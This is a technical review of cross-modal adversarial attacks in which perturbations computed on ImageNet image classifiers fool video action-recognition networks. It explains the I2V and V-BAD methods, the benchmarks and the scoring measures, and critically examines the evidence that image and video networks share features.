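# Fooling Action Recognition Networks with Adversarial Perturbations Made on Image Classifiers

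## Video classifiers, adversarial perturbations and the attacker's position

Action recognition means assigning a short video to one of a fixed list of human actions, such as shaking hands or playing the violin. Neural networks do this fairly well on standard test sets, but they share a weakness with networks that classify photographs. Small, deliberately computed changes to the pixel values, called adversarial perturbations, can make a network output the wrong class while the picture looks much the same to a person.

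An attacker ordinarily computes an adversarial perturbation on the network under attack, or on another network that takes the same kind of input. In *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) instead computed perturbations on image classifiers and added them to the frames of videos. The classifiers had learned only from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they combined four such classifiers, video networks misclassified on average 66% of the test videos from one collection and 78% from another. In this literature, the image classifier is called the surrogate model and the video network is called the target model. A perturbation transfers when the attacker computes it on the surrogate and it also causes the target to err.

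### What a video network takes in and returns

A video network takes as input a clip, which is a fixed number of frames sampled from the video. The clip is a block of numbers of size T × H × W × C, for frames, height, width and colour channels. Wei and colleagues used clips of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, or about 4.8 million numbers. The network scores each action on its list and predicts the one with the highest score.

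Most videos are longer than one clip, so researchers often run the network on several clips and average the scores. Hara, Kataoka and Satoh (2017), in *Can Spatiotemporal 3D CNNs Retrace the History of 2D CNNs and ImageNet?*, cut each video into consecutive 16-frame clips and averaged over all of them. Feichtenhofer, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *SlowFast Networks for Video Recognition*, took three crops from each of ten clips per video and averaged the 30 sets of scores. A perturbation that covers a single clip therefore affects only some of the scores being averaged.

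The designs differ mainly in how they combine information from different frames. The crudest option is to apply an image classifier to every frame and pool the results. Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, point out that this throws away the order of the frames, so that opening a door and closing it become indistinguishable. Their own network, I3D, uses 3D convolution: each filter covers a small region of the picture and several neighbouring frames at once. They built it by "inflating" an image classifier. An N × N image filter *w* becomes an N × N × N video filter when one copies it N times along the time axis and divides each copy by N. On a video that consists of one image *x* repeated, the response is then

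$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{N}\,(w * x) = w * x,$$

exactly the response of the original filter to the image. An I3D network built this way therefore starts its training on video as a working ImageNet classifier. Hara and colleagues took the other road and trained 3D convolutional networks from scratch. Theirs were 3D versions of the ResNet, an image network whose shortcut connections let a signal bypass some layers, and accuracy on a large video collection kept rising up to a depth of 152 layers.

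A 3D convolution covers only a few adjacent frames, and a network has to stack many of them to relate distant moments. Wang, Girshick and colleagues (2017), in *Non-local Neural Networks*, added a block that does so in one step. It replaces the feature at position *i* by a weighted sum over all positions *j* in space and time:

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\mathcal{C}(x)} \sum_{j} f(x_i, x_j)\, g(x_j).$$

Here *f* measures how strongly two positions are related, *g* is a learned linear map of the feature at *j*, and the factor in front normalises the sum. (In this formula *f* and *g* are parts of one block; further on, the same letters stand for whole networks.)

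SlowFast processes video in two pathways. From a 64-frame clip, the Slow pathway takes 4 frames and uses many channels to capture appearance, while the Fast pathway takes 32 frames and uses an eighth as many channels to capture motion. Lateral connections feed the Fast features into the Slow pathway.

In *Temporal Pyramid Network for Action Recognition*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020) also wanted to capture differences in speed, such as those between walking, jogging and running, but without a separate pathway for each frame rate. Deeper layers of a 3D network already cover longer stretches of time, so their Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN) collects features from several depths of one network, brings them to a common size and merges them. Wei and colleagues attack six models in their experiments, using non-local networks, SlowFast and TPN, each built on 3D ResNets of 50 and 101 layers.

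TimeSformer, introduced by Bertasius, Wang and Torresani (2021) in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?*, classifies video without convolution. It adapts the vision transformer, an image network that cuts a picture into square patches and uses attention, an operation that lets every patch draw on the others through learned weights. With 8 frames and 196 patches per frame, attention over the whole clip takes 1,569 comparisons for each patch. The "divided" version first compares a patch with the patches at the same place in the other frames, then with the patches in its own frame. This takes 206 comparisons for each patch and was slightly more accurate in their tests.

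### The datasets

Four collections of labelled videos supply nearly all the test material.

| Dataset | Action classes | Clips | Length of a clip | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 101 | 13,320 | 7.2 s on average | YouTube |
| HMDB-51 | 51 | 6,766 | about 3 s on average | films and web videos |
| Kinetics-400 | 400 | 306,245 | about 10 s | YouTube, one clip per video |
| Something-Something v2 | 174 | 220,847 | 2 to 6 s | acted by crowd workers |

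The figures for UCF-101 come from *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012). Kay, Carreira and colleagues, who built Kinetics as a successor to UCF-101 and HMDB-51, add in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset* (2017) that the 13,320 clips in UCF-101 come from only about 2,500 videos, so many share a performer and a background. Counts for HMDB-51 vary slightly, and the official page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, lists 6,849 clips.

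In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) objected that a single frame is often enough to guess the label in older video datasets. For Something-Something, they gave crowd workers templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and let them choose the objects, which makes the object a poor clue to the label. *On the effectiveness of task granularity for transfer learning* (Mahdisoltani, Fleet and colleagues, 2018) tested how well a still image predicts the label in the larger second version. A classifier using ImageNet features from the middle frame reached about 13% accuracy. Averaging the predictions over 48 frames raised this to 17 to 18%, and using a recurrent layer, which processes the frames in order, raised it to up to 32%.

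An ablation of TimeSformer shows the same contrast. When Bertasius and colleagues removed all attention across time, accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.9% on Kinetics-400, but from 59.5% to 36.6% on Something-Something v2. This matters for attacks made with image models, because a perturbation that spoils only the appearance of single frames disrupts nearly all the information needed to classify Kinetics videos, but perhaps much less of what is needed for Something-Something.

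### Perturbations and how to compute them

Write *f* for the video network, *x* for a clip, *y* for its true label and δ for the perturbation, a block of numbers of the same size as the clip. The attacker wants

$$f(x + \delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon.$$

The L∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, so the condition caps every change at the budget ε. The usual budget is 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, so a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The norm does not limit how many values change, and in practice the attacker changes almost all of them. Papers tend to call the result imperceptible, but the budget limits only the size of each change and does not guarantee that viewers will miss it. The attack is untargeted, which means that any wrong answer counts as success. A targeted attack would have to make the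 network output one particular wrong class.

The standard recipes assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker holds the network's weights and can compute gradients through it. Let *g* be such a network and *J* its classification loss, a number that grows as the score of the correct class falls. The gradient of *J* with respect to the input indicates, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. For small changes the loss is roughly linear,

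$$J(g(x+\delta), y) \approx J(g(x), y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(g(x), y),$$

and under the L∞ budget the right-hand side is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. That is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(g(x), y)\big).$$

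The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x_k + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(g(x_k), y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Most papers call the same update projected gradient descent (PGD), usually with a random starting point within the budget.

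More steps make the perturbation stronger against *g*, but they also fit it to the peculiarities of *g*, which can hurt transfer. Momentum and input diversity counteract this. Momentum adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step, which steadies the update direction. Input diversity randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient computation, so the perturbation has to work on many versions of it.

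### What the attacker has and lacks

The attacker here has only black-box access to the video network, without its weights or gradients. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides black-box attacks on video into two types. In a query attack, the attacker repeatedly submits altered videos to the target and adjusts them according to its outputs, which takes many queries because a video contains so many numbers. In a transfer attack, the attacker creates the perturbation entirely on another model. Some query attacks also use an ImageNet model to reduce the number of queries, but a pure transfer attack needs no queries to the target.

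The attacker in Wei and colleagues therefore has an ImageNet classifier with its weights and the video they want to alter, whose pixel values they can change directly. They have no video network and receive no output from the target. This is less access than most transfer attacks assume. In *From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), for comparison, the attacker doesn't know the target's task, data or weights but has the openly available video model from which the target was built.

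This position makes the formulas above hard to apply, because they require a label *y* from the surrogate's own classes. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, all of them things recognisable in a photograph. "Shaking hands" is not among them, so the attacker has no correct class whose score the gradient could push down. The attacker could use the classifier's own prediction for each frame, but the perturbation would then push away from an object class that has no fixed relation to the action. A common solution is to replace *J* with a feature loss, which drives the surrogate's internal activations away from their clean values and needs no label. The signs, steps and clipping in the update rules stay the same.

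Naseer, Mahmood and colleagues (2023) ran all four variants this way in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Using Dynamic Cues*, with a budget of 16 and twenty steps for the iterative ones. One of their surrogates was a vision transformer trained on unlabelled ImageNet pictures with a method called DINO. The target, a TimeSformer, classified 90.6% of clean UCF-101 videos correctly. Its accuracy fell to 71.0% after one-step FGSM but only to 81.7% after PGD, so the twenty-step attack transferred worse than the single step. Adding momentum lowered accuracy to 71.3%, and adding input diversity as well lowered it to 64.9%.

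In the main part of their work, however, Naseer and colleagues assume the attacker has access to the target's training videos. They use these videos and their action labels to adapt the image model, which makes a classification loss available again. Their experiments therefore test something somewhat different from experiments with an unmodified ImageNet classifier, even where both papers describe attacks from image models.

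### Two ways to keep score

The attack success rate is the share of attacked videos that the target misclassifies. If the target classified 200 videos correctly before the attack and misclassifies 150 of them afterward, the rate is 75%. Wei and colleagues use this measure on one video per class, chosen from those that all six of their target networks classify correctly, which gives 400 videos for Kinetics-400 and 101 for UCF-101. Each UCF-101 video therefore changes the rate by about one percentage point. Videos that all six networks classify correctly are probably among the easier ones, so an attack might do somewhat better on an ordinary selection.

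Adversarial accuracy is the share of attacked videos that the target still classifies correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack. Naseer and colleagues report it on 1,500 randomly chosen validation videos from Kinetics-400, including those the target misclassifies even without an attack. In their best-known result, TimeSformer falls from 75.6% to 35.8%, or from 1,134 correct videos to 537.

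The attack caused the classifier to mislabel at least 597 of the 1,134 videos it had originally classified correctly, a success rate of 52.6%. The true rate is a little higher if the perturbation also corrected some earlier mistakes. Accuracy under attack was 35.8%, which gives an error rate of 64.2%, but this overstates the attack's success because 24.4% of the videos were already misclassified before the attack. The same experiment can therefore be reported as a drop of 39.8 points in accuracy, a success rate of about 53%, or an error rate of about 64%.

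Both measures assume a fixed list of classes, so models that answer in sentences need a different measure. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026), which studies models that describe driving scenes, measures success by how far the meaning of the description shifts.

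## Why a perturbation made on an image model disturbs a video model

The usual explanation is that image and video networks compute similar intermediate features. The early layers of an image classifier respond to edges, textures and simple shapes, and a video network needs much the same information to recognise a violin or a swimming pool. A perturbation that scrambles these features in the image classifier should also scramble them in the video network, whose later layers then choose an action from bad input. Wei and colleagues built their attack on this idea, which they drew partly from an earlier query attack in which guidance from image models had proved useful. The idea is plausible, but their measurements support it less strongly than they appear to. Many video networks also start training with weights from an image classifier, which could account for some of the transfer.

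### An image model as a guide for queries

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) introduced the earlier attack, V-BAD, and presented it as the first black-box attack on video networks. The attacker may submit altered videos to the target up to 300,000 times and receives the top label and its probability each time. Estimating the gradient for every pixel value from these answers would take too many queries, so V-BAD gets a pattern of changes from ImageNet classifiers and uses the queries to correct it.

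In each round, the attacker runs the frames through three ImageNet classifiers and computes the gradient that would pull each frame's features toward those of random noise. The signs of this gradient form the "tentative perturbation". The attacker then divides every frame into an 8 × 8 grid, which gives 2,048 patches for a 32-frame clip, and uses natural evolution strategies to find a weight for each patch. This method tries 48 random combinations of weights on the target and averages them, counting each according to the loss it produced. Finally, the attacker multiplies each patch of the tentative perturbation by its weight and takes one PGD step in the resulting direction.

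Let *u*⁽ᵐ⁾ be the tentative perturbation inside patch *m*, scaled to length 1 and set to zero everywhere else, and let *g* be the true gradient of the attack loss on the target. If the estimates were perfect, the corrected direction would be

$$\hat{g} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(u^{(m)} \cdot g\big)\, u^{(m)},$$

which is the projection of *g* onto the patch directions. A weight can be negative, in which case the attacker reverses the proposed pattern in that patch.

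Jiang and colleagues attacked an I3D network and a "CNN+LSTM". The latter runs an ImageNet ResNet-101 on each frame and passes the features to an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer. The budget was 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, or about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255. As a baseline they used SR-BAD, a version of the same search that replaces the image models' pattern with a constant one and groups pixels at random instead of into squares. Both versions succeeded on at least 98% of videos in untargeted attacks, but they needed different numbers of queries:

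| Target | Dataset | Average queries, SR-BAD | Average queries, V-BAD | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | UCF-101 | 5,143 | 3,642 | 29% |
| I3D | HMDB-51 | 1,863 | 1,152 | 38% |
| I3D | Kinetics-400 | 1,496 | 1,012 | 32% |
| CNN+LSTM | UCF-101 | 8,674 | 784 | 91% |
| CNN+LSTM | HMDB-51 | 684 | 197 | 71% |
| CNN+LSTM | Kinetics-400 | 1,181 | 293 | 75% |

Some of the reduction may come from the square patches, but they don't obviously explain why V-BAD helped so much more against the CNN+LSTM. A more likely reason is that this target contains an ImageNet classifier. The attacker's three classifiers (a ResNet-50 and two networks of another design, DenseNet) have different weights from the target's ResNet-101, but they were trained on the same photographs. Jiang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the CNN+LSTM's results in targeted attacks. Those attacks needed many more queries,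 34,260 to 84,294 on average, and succeeded on 93% to 100% of videos.

A separate test on 20 UCF-101 classes, which kept the square patches and changed only the pattern, showed that the image models do help the search. Random patterns needed 107,499 queries on average and succeeded on 95% of videos, while patterns from a single ResNet-50 needed 57,361 and always succeeded. A constant pattern needed only 51,786, but it failed on 30% of the videos, and the average leaves out failed attacks. These query counts are on the scale of targeted attacks.

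However, a perturbation made on image models does not by itself point along the video model's gradient. Jiang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between this tentative perturbation and the target model's true gradient on 50 UCF-101 videos. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. It was −0.00027 before correction by queries and 0.0047 after. Two random directions in a space of *d* dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 1/√*d*, or roughly 0.0005 for a clip of 4.8 million values, so the uncorrected perturbation was practically unrelated to the gradient. Perhaps the image models supply a useful local texture in each patch, often with the wrong sign, and the queries correct the sign.

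This does not rule out transfer without queries. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and a perturbation that uses the full budget can disrupt a network's features without following the gradient. But V-BAD is not evidence for such transfer either, because it uses queries to steer the perturbation.

### Comparing the features directly

Wei and colleagues looked for similar features in image and video networks. They ran 400 randomly selected Kinetics-400 videos through four image classifiers and three video networks, averaged each network's intermediate features over the videos, and computed the cosine similarity between each image model's average and each video model's. For the main comparison, they used the first block of each video network and the layer of each image model that gave the highest similarity. In their supplement, they repeated the comparison for the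 second to fourth blocks and reported values from 0.07 to 0.38. They concluded that the two feature spaces are "similar to a certain extent".

A cosine of 0.2 is hard to interpret here because it depends on the order of a layer's channels, which is arbitrary. Each channel records how strongly one learned pattern is present. Renumbering a layer's channels and adjusting the next layer to match leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes its cosine with every other network. Two independently trained networks could therefore compute identical features and still have a low cosine. The image models' layers also differ in width, and Wei and colleagues do not explain how they matched features of different sizes.

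A positive value is no proof of similarity either. Layers in these networks normally end with a ReLU, an operation that sets negative values to zero, and two vectors without negative entries never have a negative cosine. If their entries are otherwise unrelated, the expected value is about

$$\cos(a,b) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+c_a^2)(1+c_b^2)}},$$

where *c* is the standard deviation of a vector's entries divided by their mean. This gives 0.5 when both values of *c* are 1, 0.2 when they are 2, and 0.1 when they are 3. Unrelated features with values of *c* between about 1.3 and 3.6 would cover the whole reported range. A simple control would be to shuffle the channels of one network many times and see how often the cosine comes out as high, but Wei and colleagues do not report one. Another option is to compute, within each network, how similar every pair of videos is, and then to compare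 the two lists of similarities. That requires no correspondence between channels.

Wei and colleagues also found nearly the same cosines for videos they had attacked with FGSM and BIM on the video networks. No value in the supplement changed by more than 0.07. They infer that adversarial perturbations hardly affect the similarity of the feature spaces. But they averaged over 400 videos before comparing, which largely cancels changes that go in different directions in different videos.

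The paper next measures how perturbations affect individual channels. It computes the perturbations with BIM on NL-101, a 101-layer non-local video network, and records the average activation of the 2,048 channels just before the final classification layer. The activations shift both in NL-101 and in an image ResNet-101 that was not used in the attack. This shows that one perturbation can disturb both kinds of network, but it was made on a video model and tested on an image model, and the attacker needs the reverse. Random noise of the same size would be the natural comparison, because it also shifts activations.

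A shift in activations also does not guarantee a wrong answer. BIM perturbations visibly changed the activations of an image model, but in the supplement, those computed on NL-101 fooled video networks of other designs on only about 11% of the Kinetics-400 videos.

The third measurement was made during an attack. Wei and colleagues' method lowers the cosine similarity between an image model's clean and attacked features over 60 iterations. After each iteration, they also computed the same similarity for a video network's features. Comparing each network only with itself avoids the problem of channel order. The two similarities fell together. Their Pearson correlation was between 0.92 and 0.99 for SlowFast-101 and between 0.95 and 0.99 for TPN-101, depending on the image model.

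Perturbations made on the image model change the video network's features, which is useful evidence that the attack carries over from images to video. The high correlations between the two models' similarity curves add little, because any two steadily falling curves correlate highly, whatever the cause. Pearson correlation also ignores how far each curve falls. Suppose the image model's similarity goes through 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 while the video network's goes through 1.00, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.91. The correlation is exactly 1, yet the video features have barely changed. The correlations therefore cannot establish that the attack makes the video features orthogonal to their clean values, though Wei and colleagues take them as a sign of this. One would have to compare the drop in similarity with the drop caused by random perturbations of the same size, and then check whether the videos with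 the largest drops are the ones the video network misclassifies.

The best evidence that image and video networks share features is that the attack works. Perturbations made on AlexNet, an image classifier with a quite different architecture from a 3D ResNet, fooled each of the six target networks on 44% to 70% of the Kinetics-400 videos. Something that AlexNet relies on must also matter to the video networks, but we can't tell from the success rates how they came to share it.

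### Weight inflation

The perturbation may carry over because many video networks start from an image classifier's weights, which are adapted to video by inflation, the procedure behind I3D. Wolfram Research's *3D-Inflated ResNet-50 Trained on Kinetics 400 Data* describes inflation as implicit pretraining on static videos, each made by repeating one ImageNet picture. Before it is trained on video, an inflated network processes such a clip just as the image classifier processes the picture, so a perturbation that is the same in every frame changes the features of both networks in the same way.

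In some designs the correspondence is even closer. For TPN, Yang and colleagues used a 3D ResNet whose filters cover only a single frame up to the third of its five stages. Inflating an image filter to this size copies it once, so the early layers start out as an image network that processes the frames one by one. Training on video then changes the weights, and how much similarity remains depends on how much they change.

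Inflation also gives the channels of the two networks the same order, at least at the start of training. A high cosine similarity between the features of an inflated ResNet-101 and those of the classifier it came from would therefore be meaningful. But it would suggest that the video model inherited its features from the classifier's weights, not that the two networks learned the same features independently.

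The design papers differ on how training begins:

| Target | Starting weights |
|---|---|
| Non-local networks | ImageNet, according to the comparison table of Feichtenhofer and colleagues |
| SlowFast | random |
| TPN | ImageNet by default |
| CNN+LSTM in V-BAD | ImageNet ResNet-101 as the frame network |
| I3D in V-BAD | pretrained on Kinetics-400; earlier origin not stated |

It is less clear which weights Wei and colleagues attacked. They write that they trained all six target models "from scratch" on Kinetics-400 and then fine-tuned them on UCF-101. The same researchers also released code for a companion attack on the same six architectures, from Wei, Chen and colleagues' *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (2022). According to the code's instructions, the Kinetics-400 models are ready-made ones from GluonCV, a public software library.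 If both studies used these models, the researchers did not train them on Kinetics-400 themselves, and some may have started from ImageNet weights.

The configuration files in that code do not show which weights the six targets started training from. They contain the line "PRETRAINED: False", but in GluonCV's tutorial, *Getting Started with Pre-trained I3D Models on Kinetcis400*, that setting controls whether the program loads a model already trained on Kinetics, whatever weights that training started from. Judging from the design papers, the non-local networks and TPN likely started from ImageNet weights, and SlowFast likely started from random ones.

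Suppose the non-local networks started from image-model weights and SlowFast did not. If inherited weights were the main cause of transfer, perturbations made on an image ResNet-101 should fool the non-local networks more often than SlowFast. On UCF-101 they did, with success rates of 71% for NL-101 and 50% for SlowFast-101. On Kinetics-400 the order was reversed, with 56% for NL-101 and 75% for SlowFast-101. The architectures differ in too many other ways for this to be a clean test, but the results do not consistently support inheritance as the main cause.

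The AlexNet result is more informative because no 3D ResNet can inherit filters from AlexNet. A target therefore does not need the surrogate's weights to be vulnerable, though it might still be vulnerable partly because it began with weights learned from the same photographs. AlexNet's perturbations fooled SlowFast-101 on 62% of the Kinetics-400 videos. If SlowFast-101 started from random weights, image and video training must have produced similar features independently.

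A perturbation made on an image model might disturb even a video network trained only on Kinetics-400, because much of that dataset is recognisable from single frames and the network still has to learn about appearance. The PyTorchVideo library's *Model Zoo and Benchmarks* lists two networks without any pretraining that take the same number of frames. I3D reaches 73.3% accuracy, and C2D, which has no convolution across time, reaches 71.5%. The small gap suggests that features of individual frames account for most of the accuracy, even without ImageNet pretraining.

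### Separating inheritance from independent similarity

To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train several copies of one video architecture on Kinetics-400 with the same schedule, varying only the starting weights. Half would start with random weights and half with the inflated weights of the same ImageNet classifier. SlowFast is a good candidate because Feichtenhofer and colleagues found that ImageNet pretraining changed its accuracy by no more than 0.3 percentage points, so differences in vulnerability would not simply reflect differences in accuracy.

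The attacker would compute one set of perturbations on A, a second on a classifier B with the same architecture and training pictures but a different random start, and a third on a classifier of another design, such as AlexNet. Every copy would be tested on the same perturbed videos, chosen from those that all copies classify correctly when clean. If inherited filters matter, perturbations from A should fool the inflated copies more often than those from B, but should have no such advantage against the randomly started copies. If the benefit comes from ImageNet training more generally, perturbations from A and B should work equally well, and both should fool the inflated copies more often than the other copies. If networks learn similar features regardless of their start, all copies should be about equally vulnerable.

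Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report such an experiment, but one could run a rough version with little effort using public models. PyTorchVideo's 50-layer I3D had no pretraining, while MMAction2's *recognition models* include a 50-layer I3D that started from ImageNet weights and reaches 72.7% accuracy. The two are close in accuracy, but they sample frames differently and come from different training code, so a gap in attack success between them would be only weak evidence that pretraining matters. A firm answer would require training the matched copies.

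## Perturbing each frame separately

The simplest way to apply an image attack to video is to perturb each frame independently and then put the frames back in order. Wei and colleagues do this in their attack, Image To Video (I2V). It uses no action label and no information about motion, so its results are a baseline for more elaborate attacks.

### The attack step by step

The attacker chooses an ImageNet classifier *g* and one of its middle layers, *l*. Let *g*ₗ(*x*ⁱ) be the activations at that layer for the *i*-th frame, written as one long vector. In ResNet-101 the chosen layer has 512 channels on a 28 × 28 grid, so the vector has about 401,000 entries. The attacker looks for a perturbation δⁱ that turns this vector as far as possible from its clean direction:

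$$\min_{\delta^i}\; \frac{g_l(x^i+\delta^i)\cdot g_l(x^i)}{\|g_l(x^i+\delta^i)\|\,\|g_l(x^i)\|} \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta^i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon.$$

The quantity to be minimised is the cosine similarity between the perturbed and the clean features. The procedure for one clip is as follows:

1. Run the clean frame through the classifier and store the activations at layer *l*.
2. Set every value of the perturbation to 0.01 on the scale of 0 to 255.
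3. Run the perturbed frame through the classifier, compute the cosine similarity and work out its gradient for every pixel value.
4. Change the perturbation with one step of the Adam optimiser, using a step size of 0.005 on a scale of 0 to 1. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 60 updates.
5. Clip the result so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than 16.
6. Do the same for all other frames and reassemble the clip.

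The tiny starting value in step 2 has a purpose. Write *u* for the clean features and *v* for the perturbed ones. The gradient of their cosine with respect to *v* is

$$\nabla_v \cos(v,u) = \frac{1}{\|v\|}\left(\frac{u}{\|u\|} - \cos(v,u)\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right),$$

which is zero when *v* = *u*. An attacker who started from the unchanged frame would sit exactly at the maximum of the cosine and have no direction in which to move. A change of a hundredth of a grey level is enough to get away from that point.

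The gradient is still very small there, but this has little effect on the step size in Adam, a method mostly used to train neural networks. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel value's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. A step of 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels, so a pixel value that keeps moving the same way reaches its limit of 16 grey levels after 13 of the 60 steps. The published algorithm clips only after the last step. Clipping after every step, as BIM does, would keep Adam from optimizing changes that the attacker later has to remove.

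For a clip of 32 frames, the attack takes 1,920 forward and backward passes through the image classifier. The attacker can process the frames in parallel because I2V computes each frame's perturbation independently. If the frames were shuffled first, I2V would compute the same 32 perturbations in the shuffled order. Wang, Guo and Wang, who later extended the attack, object that I2V therefore treats a video as "an orderless image set" (*Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, 2023).

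In their supplement, Wei and colleagues show four attacked clips as rows of stills and conclude that the changes do not affect a human viewer's judgment. But stills cannot show the flicker that may appear when a clip plays with a separate perturbation on each frame.

### Why a lower cosine can change the answer

Wei and colleagues explain their choice of objective with a simplified case in which *l* is the last layer before classification. The classifier then scores class *k* as the product *W*ₖ · *v* of that class's weights with the features, and predicts the class with the highest score. They argue that if it classifies the clean frame correctly, the correct class's weights must point in much the same direction as the clean features. Turning the features away from their clean direction then also turns them away from those weights, which lowers the correct class's score.

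An invented example with three features and two classes shows how this works and where it can fail. The weights are (0.8, 0.6, 0) for "playing the violin" and (0, 1, 0) for "swimming".

| Features | Cosine with clean features | Violin score | Swimming score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 0), clean | 1.00 | 5.0 | 3.0 | violin |
| (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 | 1.8 | 3.0 | swimming |
| (4, 3, 12) | 0.38 | 5.0 | 3.0 | violin |

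In the second row, the perturbation reduces to zero the feature that the violin score mostly depends on. The cosine is (4·0 + 3·3 + 0·4) / (5·5) = 0.36, and the prediction flips. In the third row, the cosine is almost as low, but the perturbation only increases a feature that neither class uses, so both scores stay the same.

The derivation avoids the third case in part by assuming that all feature vectors have length 1. When the third vector is rescaled to that length, its violin score is lower than the clean vector's, 0.38 instead of 1. But its swimming score is also lower, 0.23 instead of 0.6. The prediction is still "violin", because an error requires some other class to score higher than the correct one.

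The argument also requires the weights and the clean features to be closely aligned, which Wei and colleagues assume but do not measure. Suppose the angle between them is 20° and the attack turns the features by 90°. The new angle is then at least 70°, and if the features keep the same length, the score falls to at most 36% of its old value. But if the original angle was 60°, the new one could be as small as 30°, and the correct class's score could rise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a class can have the highest score even when its weights are only loosely aligned with the features.

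In practice, the attacker works on a middle layer, which has no class weights, and tries to fool a different network. An earlier argument by Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, covers this case better. They point out that the "score" can be any activation that later layers need, such as the response of a unit that detects a wheel. An attack that weakens many such responses should harm a network whatever its task.

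The layers that I2V attacks all end in a ReLU, so their activations are never negative. The cosine between the clean and perturbed frames' activations can therefore reach zero only if every entry that was active for the clean frame is inactive for the perturbed one. An attack that came close to this would remove almost all the activity that the later layers had responded to. At intermediate values, the attacker can't tell whether the perturbation has removed useful activity or only added useless activity.

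### Choosing the layer

Wei and colleagues tried four depths in each of their four image classifiers and measured the attack's average success against the six video networks trained on Kinetics-400. In every classifier, the second or third depth worked better than both the shallowest and the deepest. They chose the second of four blocks in ResNet-101, the third of eight modules in SqueezeNet, the third ReLU in AlexNet and the ninth of thirteen ReLUs in VGG-16.

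Lu and colleagues had seen the same pattern when they attacked VGG-16 to fool networks that locate or outline objects. They suggest that the pixel budget limits how much an attack can change the activations in the first layers. Their objective reduces the spread of the activations, and they suggest it has little effect near the output because the spread there is already small. The first explanation probably applies to I2V as well. For the deepest layers, a likelier reason in I2V's case is that they separate the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and many of those distinctions are irrelevant to a video network.

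The number of steps and the step size come from a similar search on ResNet-101. With few or small steps, the cosine similarity was still falling when the attack ended. With larger steps, the attack needed fewer of them.

These choices all rest on success rates against the same six video networks used in the main results, so an attacker without a video network could not have made them this way. The effect on the reported rates is probably modest, because there were only four layers to choose from and middle layers worked best for every classifier. A stricter test would have chosen the settings on one set of video networks and reported success on another.

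### Success rates by surrogate

Any change of up to 16 grey levels may do some damage, so Wei and colleagues compared I2V with Dispersion Reduction (DR), a method by Lu and colleagues that also needs no labels. DR lowers the standard deviation of the activations in a middle layer, much like reducing the contrast of a photograph. This shrinks the differences that later layers use to recognise objects.

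The table gives average success rates over the six video networks, in percent.

| Surrogate | UCF-101, DR | UCF-101, I2V | Kinetics-400, DR | Kinetics-400, I2V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20.8 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 41.4 | 75.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 14.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 54.3 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 27.5 | 55.3 |
| All four together | – | 65.7 | – | 77.9 |

I2V beats DR with every surrogate, and with ResNet-101 it succeeds about three times as often on UCF-101. One reason may be that DR shrinks the differences between features but tends to preserve their order, which may be enough for the later layers to classify the video correctly. I2V's objective favors perturbations that change which features are strong. In the toy example, halving the standard deviation of the clean features (4, 3, 0) while keeping their mean, as DR might, gives roughly (3.2, 2.7, 1.2).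 The cosine with the clean features is still 0.96, and "violin" still has the higher score, 4.1 to 2.7.

The comparison may somewhat understate DR's strength, however, because Wei and colleagues ran DR with settings they had tuned for I2V. Lu and colleagues used 100 steps of 4 grey levels each and found that their attack kept improving beyond 20 steps. Better settings seem unlikely to close the 42-point gap, but they could narrow it. Neither table of results compares DR with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of DR's 14 to 41% comes from its objective.

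The attacks succeeded more often on Kinetics-400 than on UCF-101 for every surrogate and both methods. Kinetics-400 has four times as many classes, many of them similar, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to make a network misclassify a video. The target networks were also less accurate on Kinetics-400 before the attack, at 75 to 80% compared with 81 to 90% on UCF-101. Wei and colleagues also sampled the clips differently, taking every other frame from a stretch of 64 for Kinetics-400 and 32 consecutive frames for UCF-101. They did not vary these factors separately.

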